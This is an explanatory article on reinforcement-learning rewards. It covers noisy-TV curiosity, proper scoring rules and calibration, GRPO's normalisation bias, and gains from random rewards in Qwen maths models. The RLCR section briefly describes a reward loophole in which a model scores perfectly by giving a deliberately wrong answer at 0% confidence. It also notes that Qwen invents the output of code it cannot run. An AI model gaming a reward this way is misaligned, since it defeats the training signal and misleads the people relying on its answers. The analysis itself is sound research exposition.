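Better training would not fix this, as *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves with a simple example. A machine has an alarm that may ring once or never. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, but doing so switches off a display of random colours whose odds the agent already knows. Each new colour gives 1 bit of surprise and teaches the agent nothing. If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, every policy that maximises total surprise skips the inspection.

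### Rewarding what can still be learned

Most remedies try to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more experience can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, so more experience can't reduce it. An agent should explore to reduce epistemic uncertainty and ignore aleatoric uncertainty.

One approach rewards the agent for learning progress, which is the improvement in its predictions, but this is hard to measure. Suppose a model moves its prediction a fraction α of the way towards each new image. Its error on that image always falls by the fraction α, even if the image is pure noise. An agent rewarded for this fall will keep getting rewards for watching the television.

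Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, instead train a second network to estimate how much error will remain once the model has learned all it can. The reward is the current error minus this noise floor. They tested it in a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Cells in one half of the grid kept their patterns, while cells in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The best prediction for a random pixel is halfway between black and white, which gives an error of 0.5 per pixel and about 7.07 for the whole pattern.

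The table shows how well the model predicted the learnable half after 35,000 steps. Two of the methods use random network distillation, which gives a reward when one network fails to match the output of a fixed network on an unfamiliar input.

| What earned the reward | Final error on learnable cells |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Network distillation on the pixels | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
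| Fall in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Network distillation on the cell's position | 2.22 |
| Error above the estimated noise floor | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise floor | 1.74 |

Several forms of curiosity did worse than random movement, partly because a random walk easily reaches the learnable half of an open grid. Network distillation did well only when its input left out the noisy pixels. The results come from five runs in a deliberately simple world, and Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested their method in larger ones.

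Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested a related method in more complex environments. A second network estimates what the prediction error on a new observation would have been before the model's latest update. The reward is that estimate minus the model's current error. Updating the model doesn't make noise easier to predict, so the average reward for noise is zero.

In a version of the Mountain Car control task, one action replaced the agent's view with random numbers. The agent still covered 67% of the possible situations, compared with 61% for the best rival, though the results varied widely across five runs. Without the noise, the agent covered 77% and the best rival covered 91%. Protection against noise can therefore slow exploration when there is no noise to avoid.

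Another option is to reward information gain, the amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty about how the world works. In the alarm example, this makes the agent inspect the machine, as long as earlier rewards count for more. But the agent's choices can depend on how the gain is measured. Viteri and colleagues compare learning four yes-or-no facts at once with learning only three of them one at a time. If the reward is the total change in the probabilities of the 16 possible worlds, the agent earns 1.875 for the four facts and 1 for each of the three, or 3 in total, so it prefers to learn only three.

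Information gain is also hard to estimate. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) finds that practical versions often fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty and have trouble in random environments. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports better results with a different method. Its agent covered an entire 256 × 256 grid despite a region of random colours.

A designer can also limit the damage without identifying the noise. *CDE* (2025) adds a curiosity bonus when training language models, but caps it at a fraction of the size of the ordinary reward. A surprising answer can earn a little extra, but the bonus can't outweigh the ordinary reward.

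People are also drawn to randomness. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, 57 participants moved between pictures to find prizes worth 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. One choice led to 50 pictures that followed each other at random. After finding the 2-franc prize, people kept exploring this random part in later rounds, and their searches did not get shorter. Even some who had found the 4-franc prize returned to the random part.

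Most participants could afterwards draw the links leading to the prize, so forgetting the way does not easily explain their behaviour. A model that seeks novelty explained it best. An agent that seeks information gain would have stopped seeking out the random pictures once it could learn nothing more from them.

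## Which rewards teach an agent the true odds?

An agent can learn which of two outcomes is more common without learning how much more common it is. Suppose an event has an independent 70% chance of happening on each trial, and an agent gets a reward of 1 each time it correctly predicts whether the event will happen. As in the 70/30 guessing task, it does best by always predicting "yes". If it must also state a probability, its reward is the same whether it states 51%, 70% or 99%, so it cannot learn the base rate from this reward.

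A scoring rule grades the stated probability itself. The rule is proper if no statement scores better on average than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other statement scores worse. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower Brier scores are better, so developers use the negative of the score as a reward. If the true probability is p, the average Brier score is

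p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p. So if the base rate is 70%, the agent does best by stating 70%.

The log score, another strictly proper rule, is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. The table shows average rewards for an agent that always answers "yes" when the base rate is 70%.

| Stated probability | Reward for correct answers | Negative Brier score | Log score |
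|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.70 | −0.22 | −0.63 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.70 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
| 99% | 0.70 | −0.29 | −1.39 |

Even a proper score gives only a weak signal when forecasts are close to the true probability. If the true probability is 70%, forecasting 70% instead of 60% improves the Brier score by only 0.01 on average. An agent that compares the two forecasts on the same outcomes needs about 84 outcomes just to reduce the typical chance error in the average difference to 0.01.

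### Why a correctness reward leads to certainty

A language model's answers may match the base rate before reinforcement learning starts. Developers first train it to predict text, usually with the log score, so a model that has seen enough similar cases should answer "yes" with a probability of about 70%. A correctness reward is then 0.4 higher on average for "yes" than for "no", so policy-gradient training keeps pushing the probability of "yes" towards 100%.

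Some developers hold the model back with a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from their starting values. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy has log-odds of

log(0.7/0.3) + 0.4/β

for answering "yes". The probability of "yes" is then 78% at β = 1, 99.2% at β = 0.1 and almost exactly 100% at β = 0.01. Stronger optimisation erases a base rate that the model had already learned.

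An agent strongly optimised on a proper score also behaves predictably, but here its action is to state a probability. It settles on stating 70% every time.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of reward in a method called RLCR. The model answers a question and states its confidence q that the answer is right. Its reward is the correctness reward minus the Brier score, which is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

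They prove that, for any given answer, the average reward is highest when q equals the chance that the answer is right, and that the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has chance p of being right and the model sets q = p, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p.

Without the correctness term, the model could get a perfect score of 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%. An honest answer with a 70% chance of being right would average −0.21.

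Replacing the Brier score with the log score brings this loophole back, because the log score has no limit on its penalty for a confident mistake. The average reward for an honest answer becomes p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is negative for every p between 0 and about 65%. The deliberately wrong answer still earns 0, so it beats an honest answer that has a 50% chance of being right. Increasing the reward for correctness narrows this range but never eliminates it, so the guarantee requires a bounded score.

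Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without enough information. They trained other copies of the model on maths problems.

They measured calibration mainly by expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The table gives accuracy, then ECE.

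| Test | Before training | Correctness reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| Other tasks, after HotpotQA training | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Maths | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Other tasks, after maths training | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained only for correctness was right 63% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty every time. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE fell because its accuracy rose, but its calibration got worse on the unfamiliar tasks.

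RLCR's prompt also asked the model to analyse its uncertainty, but the reward mattered more. With the same prompt, the HotpotQA error of the model trained for correctness fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the analysis.

A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right, did nearly as well as RLCR. Its error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on maths. Developers can therefore recover much of the calibration after training, though they must run a second model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) calls for comparisons of the two approaches with matched data and computing budgets.

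RLCR's guarantee applies to the best policy, which training may not reach. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a later method, DCPO, that trains the answer and the stated confidence separately because improving one can interfere with improving the other.

The reward for being right can also be too small. Under RLCR, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, which is only 0.2 at 10% confidence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) adds another point for a right answer, raising the difference to 1.2. Its forecasting model became more accurate with no loss in Brier score, and it answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time.

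### How GRPO's division distorts the odds

A proper reward can still produce a badly calibrated model if the training algorithm changes it. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and gives each one an advantage:

(reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε).

The group mean serves as the policy gradient's baseline, and the constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose two of eight answers are right, and right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

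*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) explains that when rewards are 0 or 1 and the model's success rate on a question is p, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards multiplies the advantages by about 1/√(p(1 − p)). This factor is smallest at p = 0.5. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, the algorithm then maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p. Since 2 arcsin √p increases with p, the best answer to a question with a fixed correct answer is unchanged, but very easy and very hard questions get extra weight.

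With random outcomes, the division can change which answer is best. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, studied models that state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and receive the log score as a reward. GRPO scores every answer in a group against the same outcome. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the group's rewards when the outcome is yes, and σ₀ when it is no. For a large group, the average advantage of stating q is approximately

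p × (log q − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) × (log(1 − q) − μ₀)/σ₀,

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the group's mean rewards for each outcome. Without σ₁ and σ₀, this would be the correct advantage. With them, a yes outcome has weight p/σ₁ instead of p, and a no outcome has weight (1 − p)/σ₀ instead of 1 − p. The model therefore learns as if the odds of yes were

p/(1 − p) × σ₀/σ₁.

Suppose the model's statements cluster tightly around m. A small difference between two statements changes log q by an amount proportional to 1/m, and log(1 − q) by an amount proportional to 1/(1 − m). The ratio σ₀/σ₁ is therefore about m/(1 − m), and the odds that the model learns from are

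p/(1 − p) × m/(1 − m).

If the base rate is 70% and the model already outputs 70%, these odds are 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, which corresponds to 84%. Once the model outputs 84%, the target moves to 93%, then to 97%, and on towards certainty. The Brier score has the same ratio of standard deviations, so using it instead does not help. With a fair coin, the target is whatever the model already outputs, so nothing pulls the output back to 50% if it drifts by chance.

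Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own base rate, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and each answer was drawn at random at that rate. A minimal model chose a probability from 1% to 99% for each category. They also trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the results of real CRISPR experiments, which reduced the activity of one gene and measured the effect on others.

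They compared GRPO with two algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation. PPO subtracts a learned prediction of the reward, and RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group.

| Algorithm | ECE, simulated questions | ECE, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
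| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

In the simulation, GRPO ended up with forecasts of 99% for every category with a base rate above 50% and 1% for every category below it. The other three learned the base rates almost exactly. All four had the same accuracy, 75%, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. A developer who tracked only accuracy would therefore miss GRPO's overconfidence.

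Without the division, the average advantage is (G − 1)/G times the correct one, where G is the group size. This makes the updates slightly smaller but doesn't change their average direction. Bereket and Leskovec also ruled out clipping as the cause. Clipping limits how far an update can move the policy, and even very tight clipping left the simulated results almost unchanged.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to events with more than two possible outcomes. The division then weights each outcome by its true probability divided by the standard deviation of the rewards when it occurs. This can make forecasts too confident or too cautious, or move probability from one outcome to another.

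They tested this by training the language model GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. Here the Brier score sums the squared errors over all outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2. With the log score as the reward, training with the division worsened the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.779, while training without it improved the score to 0.687. Giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771.

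Under a Brier reward, the scores were 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. About half of this difference came from unusable answers, which received the worst possible score and numbered 121 with the division and 3 without it. Under both rewards, the forecasts were overconfident with the division, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

### A reward that stops at the base rate

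An agent can also express a forecast through its policy by picking "yes" with the probability it gives to the event. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, describe a reward that teaches an agent to do this. When the agent picks option a, it earns c(a) − π(a), where c(a) is 1 if the pick is right and 0 otherwise, and π(a) is its probability of picking a.

If the base rate is 70% and the agent picks "yes" with probability x, a "yes" earns 0.7 − x on average and a "no" earns x − 0.7. The agent learns to pick "yes" more often when x is below 0.7 and less often when it is above, so it settles at 0.7. This is the same probability matching that lowers people's accuracy in guessing tasks, but here it gives the correct forecast, because the agent's probabilities are its forecast.

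Antunes and colleagues' derivation takes two steps. Write ∇ for the gradient, which shows how a quantity changes with the policy's parameters. Policy gradient's average update is the sum, over all options, of π(a)(c(a) − π(a))∇log π(a). Since π(a)∇log π(a) = ∇π(a), this equals

sum of (c(a) − π(a))∇π(a) = −½∇[sum of (π(a) − c(a))²].

The sum in square brackets is the Brier score over all options, so the average update is half the score's negative gradient. This holds only if training treats the reward as a fixed number. An agent that accounted for its policy's effect on the reward would maximise its average reward by picking "yes" 60% of the time.

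Reinforcement learning is useful when the agent sees only whether its own pick was right. If developers know the right option, they can calculate the Brier gradient directly and avoid the noise of sampling a pick. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) compared direct training with reinforcement learning from outcomes in a model that gives a probability for each listed option. After a short period of direct training, reinforcement learning reached 71.7% accuracy and an expected calibration error of 0.100, compared with 72.0% and 0.093 for direct training throughout.

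### Do forecasters learn base rates from real events?

Resolved news events give developers outcomes that a model couldn't have known in advance. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained forecasting agents every day on newly resolved events, using the negative Brier score as the reward, and the agents' accuracy generally improved over eight days.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions, using a different proper scoring rule for each copy. They omitted GRPO's division. They also omitted the KL penalty because it rewards the model for staying close to its old forecasts. The answer was yes for 27.0% of the training questions and 28.5% of the 965 test questions.

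| Reward | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.110 | 0.186 |
| Log score | 0.043 | 0.165 |
| Brier score | 0.057 | 0.165 |
| Beta(8,8) score | 0.095 | 0.173 |

All the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the untrained model, as one would expect if they had learned that most of these events don't happen. The Beta(8,8) score puts most of its weight on errors near 50%, so it barely distinguishes a forecast of 5% from one of 15%. This may explain its smaller effect. Most of the comparison uses only one training run per reward, so small differences between the rewards may be due to chance.

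A model can be well calibrated without being able to judge individual events. A forecaster that ignored the questions and always stated 27% would have an ECE of just 0.015 on the test, but a Brier score of 0.204. All the models, including the untrained one, had better Brier scores than that, so they could tell likely events from unlikely ones. Training with the Brier reward slightly increased the chance that the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, from 72.5% to 75.1%.

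The two sets of questions had almost the same base rate, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from learning that rate. A test set in which half the answers were yes would help, since a model that had only learned to lower its forecasts should do worse on it.

Ye and colleagues also asked their models to forecast without any news articles. Training improved the average Brier score from 0.801 to 0.765, which is only slightly better than the 0.771 from giving every outcome the same probability. This suggests that the models had mostly learned to make fewer overconfident guesses and had learned little about how often different kinds of events happen.

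## Why can random rewards improve a language model?

A model can learn a base rate from a scoring rule because the reward depends on its forecast. If a coin toss decides the reward instead, every answer earns the same on average, so the reward carries no information about the task. Yet Shao, Li and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that training with random rewards made one language model much better at mathematics.

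Researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each answer had a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1, whether it was right or wrong. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems. Random rewards raised this score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers and 24.1 for rewarding only answers that matched a chosen wrong one.

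Accuracy also rose by 15 to 20 points when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1% instead of 50%. At 0.1%, only about one question in 63 had any rewarded answers among its 16. At zero, training had no effect, because GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same question, and every answer got the same reward.

Random rewards produced little improvement in models from the Llama and OLMo 2 families, and some of these models got worse. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only when the rewards were correct.

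### Why the average update is zero

GRPO makes rewarded answers more likely and unrewarded answers less likely. When rewards are random, if most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the unrewarded ones are too. Rewarding many right answers by chance therefore doesn't explain the improvement on its own, because GRPO also makes many right answers less likely.

For each question, the basic update is the average over the group of

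A(i) × ∇log π(y(i)),

where A(i) is the advantage of answer i, and ∇log π(y(i)) is the direction that makes this answer more likely. The coin tosses don't depend on the answers, so the expected value of this product is the expected advantage times the expected direction. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, and the coin treats all the answers alike, so each answer's expected advantage is zero. The expected update is therefore zero too.

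Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that when a fair coin determines each reward, every set of tosses has an equally likely opposite. For example, if four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, their advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1 produce exactly the opposite update.

Individual updates still move the model at random, as they do a policy choosing between two equal arms. The model's average behaviour can also change. If an update in one direction raises some measure of behaviour by more than the opposite update lowers it, random updates raise that measure on average. Mao and colleagues show that this effect is proportional to the square of the step size and can raise or lower the measure, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement.

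### A habit that helps with maths

Shao and colleagues looked for something useful that the model already did. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code and made up the output. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without.

Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, this shift would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, accounting for slightly less than half of the actual gain. Shao and colleagues also found that rewarding the model for avoiding repetition improved its accuracy.

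In a direct test of the effect of code, making the untrained model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, from 41.6% to 22.2%. That model already used code in 92% of its answers, but its answers without code were right more often.

Random drift could strengthen or weaken the code habit. Suppose that writing code or not were a choice between two equal arms, and the model started by writing code 65% of the time. In the continuous model of policy gradient described earlier, the log-odds have no average tendency to rise or fall, so about 64% of runs would reach 90% code before they fell to 10%. The other 36% would fall to 10% first, and their accuracy would probably suffer. Random drift alone therefore can't easily explain a gain that appears in nearly every run.

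### Does clipping favour likely answers?

Shao and colleagues suspected that the improvement came from clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can move the model. In their experiments, the model wrote 1,024 answers at a time, and GRPO split them into eight smaller batches and updated the model after each. After the first update, the model assigned the answers different probabilities than it had when it wrote them.

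GRPO measures this change for each token, a word or piece of a word, by the ratio

new probability / old probability.

With the usual limit of 0.2, GRPO stops making a rewarded token more likely once the ratio exceeds 1.2. It stops making an unrewarded token less likely once the ratio falls below 0.8. Under random rewards, the updates no longer cancel outside these limits:

| Ratio | If rewarded | If unrewarded | Average push |
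|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Up | None | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Up | Down | None |
| Above 1.2 | None | Down | Down |

A token that starts with a probability of 0.85 cannot exceed the upper limit, because its probability would have to pass 1.02. Clipping can therefore raise its probability but never lower it. A token that starts at 0.02 exceeds the limit as soon as its probability passes 0.024. Shao and colleagues conjecture that this asymmetry gradually makes the model more likely to produce what it already tends to write.

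Their experiments partly support this. Code became more common and accuracy rose consistently across random seeds when clipping was on, but the average gain disappeared without it. However, two of their three ways of avoiding clipping also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight, so the model had less opportunity to change. When they used the third, switching clipping off, the results varied widely and some runs still reached high accuracy.

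Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They derive a bound on how much clipping's upper limit changes the training signal and conclude that the effect is too small to teach the model anything useful. They do find that clipping lowers entropy, so the model spreads its probability over fewer answers. Lower entropy alone doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, since a model can become more certain of wrong answers.

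Shao and colleagues agree with the other account that clipping helps only if the model's most common habits are good ones. The two accounts differ on whether clipping concentrates the model on those habits strongly enough to explain the gains.

Mao and colleagues show that some gains occur without clipping. In 55 of their runs, no token's ratio went outside the clipping limits, yet the model improved in some of them. However, they made only one update per group of answers, so there was far less opportunity for clipping than in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

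Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ families. They propose that random rewards do less damage to stronger models, because those models write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. This may explain why random rewards harm some models less than others, but something else would have to raise accuracy for a model to improve.

### Memorised problems and low starting scores

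Qwen's training data may have included the test problems. Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with only 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Random rewards might therefore have made Qwen better at recalling answers.

Those figures come from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which repeats the random-reward experiment. Qwen2.5-Math-7B again improved noticeably, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi report that only correct rewards gave stable gains on newly generated problems.

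Shao and colleagues' results on a harder competition, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, fit this explanation. Random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on the 2024 questions. On the 2025 questions, which were newer than the model, the rewards for anything other than correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each year has only 30 questions, so small differences could be noise.

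Contamination can't easily explain every gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still did well when researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems, which suggests it had learned some methods as well as answers. Mao and colleagues also found gains on arithmetic problems they generated themselves. A model can learn from its training data how to solve a type of problem without having seen the particular problem.

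Another possibility is that the model's starting score understated its ability. Oertell and colleagues, whose work Chen and colleagues describe, attribute the reported gains to training heuristics and flaws in evaluation. In their experiments, random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

An untrained model's score can vary greatly with the prompt. When Shao and colleagues replaced the usual instructions with meaningless Latin placeholder text, the untrained model's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 68.8%. This gain of 19.4 points is almost as large as the gain from random rewards. The share of its answers in a readable format rose by only 5 percentage points, so better formatting is unlikely to explain most of the gain in accuracy.

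*Reasoning or Memorization?* likewise finds that the official chat template (the standard layout for messages to the model) substantially lowers the accuracy of Qwen's base models. Random-reward training may therefore have mostly undone the harm from an unsuitable prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several reinforcement-learning papers, including this one, for comparing trained models with weak baselines. They argue that training should at least beat better prompting.

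In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues add that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in capability. The prompt results are the best reason to accept this, because they show that the model could score nearly as well before the reinforcement learning.

### The same coin tosses, two different models

Mao and colleagues tested whether the starting model matters when the answers and rewards are the same. They compared two published checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo-2-1124-7B. The earlier checkpoint came from the end of pre-training, after the model had trained on 3,896 billion tokens of mostly web text. The later one had trained on another 5 billion tokens from a mixture with more mathematics and other high-quality material.

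Each checkpoint generated a set of answers to arithmetic word problems. The researchers trained both checkpoints on both sets, using identical coin tosses for each pair of runs. They ran each combination 16 times, with 500 updates per run, and tested the resulting models on 200 other problems.

| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
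| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets. Both checkpoints learned from the same right and wrong answers with the same rewards, so the quality of the answers cannot explain the difference. Mao and colleagues note that this result doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' analysis, which concerns models that keep writing new answers as they learn.

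The later checkpoint probably already had most of the skill it needed. When Mao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, even the earlier checkpoint gained an average of 79.5 points. It gained only 4.3 points from random rewards when it wrote its own answers during training. After only 34 billion tokens of pre-training, neither kind of reward helped by more than about half a point.

They propose that a model first acquires the knowledge it needs to benefit from correct rewards, and later becomes able to improve without them. But the later stage isn't stable. Across 12 checkpoints from the second phase of training, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

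A low starting score also leaves more room for random changes to raise accuracy than to lower it. A model with 13.5% accuracy can lose at most 13.5 points but could gain up to 86.5. A few very successful runs can therefore make the average change positive, even if most random changes don't help.

### Can a model learn from nonsense questions?

Mao and colleagues next replaced the training questions with random tokens. In one condition, they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on the last line, while in the other they made the entire prompt random. They trained an even later OLMo-2 checkpoint 32 times under each condition, always with random rewards, and tested the resulting models on real arithmetic problems.

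The checkpoint started at 20.5% accuracy. With the instruction, the best run reached 68.5%, although the training prompts contained no solvable problem. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% at every recorded test. Training without the instruction still changed the model's weights, so accuracy didn't fail to improve for lack of updates.

The instruction probably prompted answers that looked like maths solutions, and random updates then changed how the model wrote such answers. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply have learned to express its existing skill more reliably. They report the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

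The comparison has a flaw because the prompts differed in more than the instruction. The researchers removed digits and words such as "solve" and "number" from the wholly random prompts, but allowed them among the random tokens that followed the instruction. Using the same random tokens in both conditions would better isolate the instruction's effect.

Real questions can also fail to help if they are about the wrong subject. Clay and colleagues, whom Mao and colleagues cite, trained Qwen2.5-Math with random rewards on a broad set of chat prompts. The model improved little at maths, but it did improve when the training prompts were maths problems.

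### How much depends on choosing the best run?

The 80% result in the table came from only one of 16 runs. That run gained 66.5 points and accounts for almost all of the average gain of 4.5 points. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. The later checkpoint's gain from its own answers depends less on a single successful run, since the other 15 still gained about 12 points on average.

The successful run really did become better at arithmetic. With 200 test problems, the typical chance error in a score of 80% is about 3 points, far too small to explain the result. The run improved by chance during training, and someone had to check the answers to find out which run had improved.

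Random rewards are supposed to exclude any information about correctness. Mao and colleagues prove that they do so during training. The same coin tosses would have produced exactly the same models even if the answer key had been full of mistakes. But choosing the most accurate model afterwards requires the right answer key, so that step does use information about correctness.

Choosing one of 16 runs provides at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information, but Mao and colleagues point out that a single bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a poor one. If one run in 16 succeeds on average, a set of 16 runs has a 64% chance of including a success, and a set of 32 has an 87% chance. The best score therefore tends to rise as researchers add runs, even though random rewards are no more effective.

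Mao and colleagues' main measure is the average gain, which avoids this problem, but many of their graphs show the best run. They also chose some training settings after an exploratory search of 1,224 runs, only about 11% of which showed gains. Measuring those gains required correct answers, so correct answers influenced the experiment before the main runs began.

Shao and colleagues' runs with clipping improved consistently, so their 21.4-point gain doesn't depend on a lucky run in the same way. But it does depend on the model. They tested ten models and found their most striking results in the Qwen2.5-Math family, so the gain is weak evidence of what random rewards would do to a typical language model.

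### Is this superstition?

Some of the improvement is superstitious learning, because a coin toss that decides which answers to reward pairs answers with rewards by chance. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, the same checkpoint could improve enormously or hardly at all, depending on chance. Shao and colleagues' unclipped runs also varied widely. The lucky runs strengthened useful ways of answering, but this can still be superstitious learning, since a superstition doesn't have to be harmful.

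The consistent gains with clipping are harder to classify. Luck alone would have produced different habits in different runs, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B consistently moved towards writing more code. So although the random rewards kept the training going, a bias in the algorithm or the model probably determined its direction.

In both cases, random rewards can only strengthen what the model already has some tendency to do, so whether they help depends on the habit. Writing code was a good habit for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a bad one for Qwen2.5-7B, but the rewards were decided by coin toss and did not depend on whether writing code helped.

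### Rewards that are only partly random

Developers rarely reward answers at random, but their automatic checkers make mistakes. A checker that compares text may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which 38.5% of the 226,000 answers a checker had rejected were correct.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe such a checker with two error rates. It accepts a wrong answer with probability f and rejects a right one with probability m. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

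f + (1 − f − m)c.

Suppose a checker rewards a fraction f of wrong answers and fails to reward a fraction m of right ones. GRPO compares answers within each group, which cancels the constant f in the expected reward, so the useful signal is proportional to J = 1 − f − m. A perfect checker has J = 1. A fair coin has f = m = 0.5, so J = 0 and the signal disappears. If J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than right ones.

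A model can still learn from a weak reward signal. If the checker gives the wrong verdict 40% of the time, right answers earn 0.6 on average and wrong ones earn 0.4, a difference of 0.2. With about 12 answers of each kind, the typical chance error in the measured difference is also 0.2, and more answers make it smaller. If the checker is wrong 49% of the time, the difference is only 0.02, and it takes about 1,250 answers of each kind to bring the chance error down to that size.

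Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. With 50% reversed, it learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4. The formula gives the average direction of learning, and a model can fail for other reasons during training.

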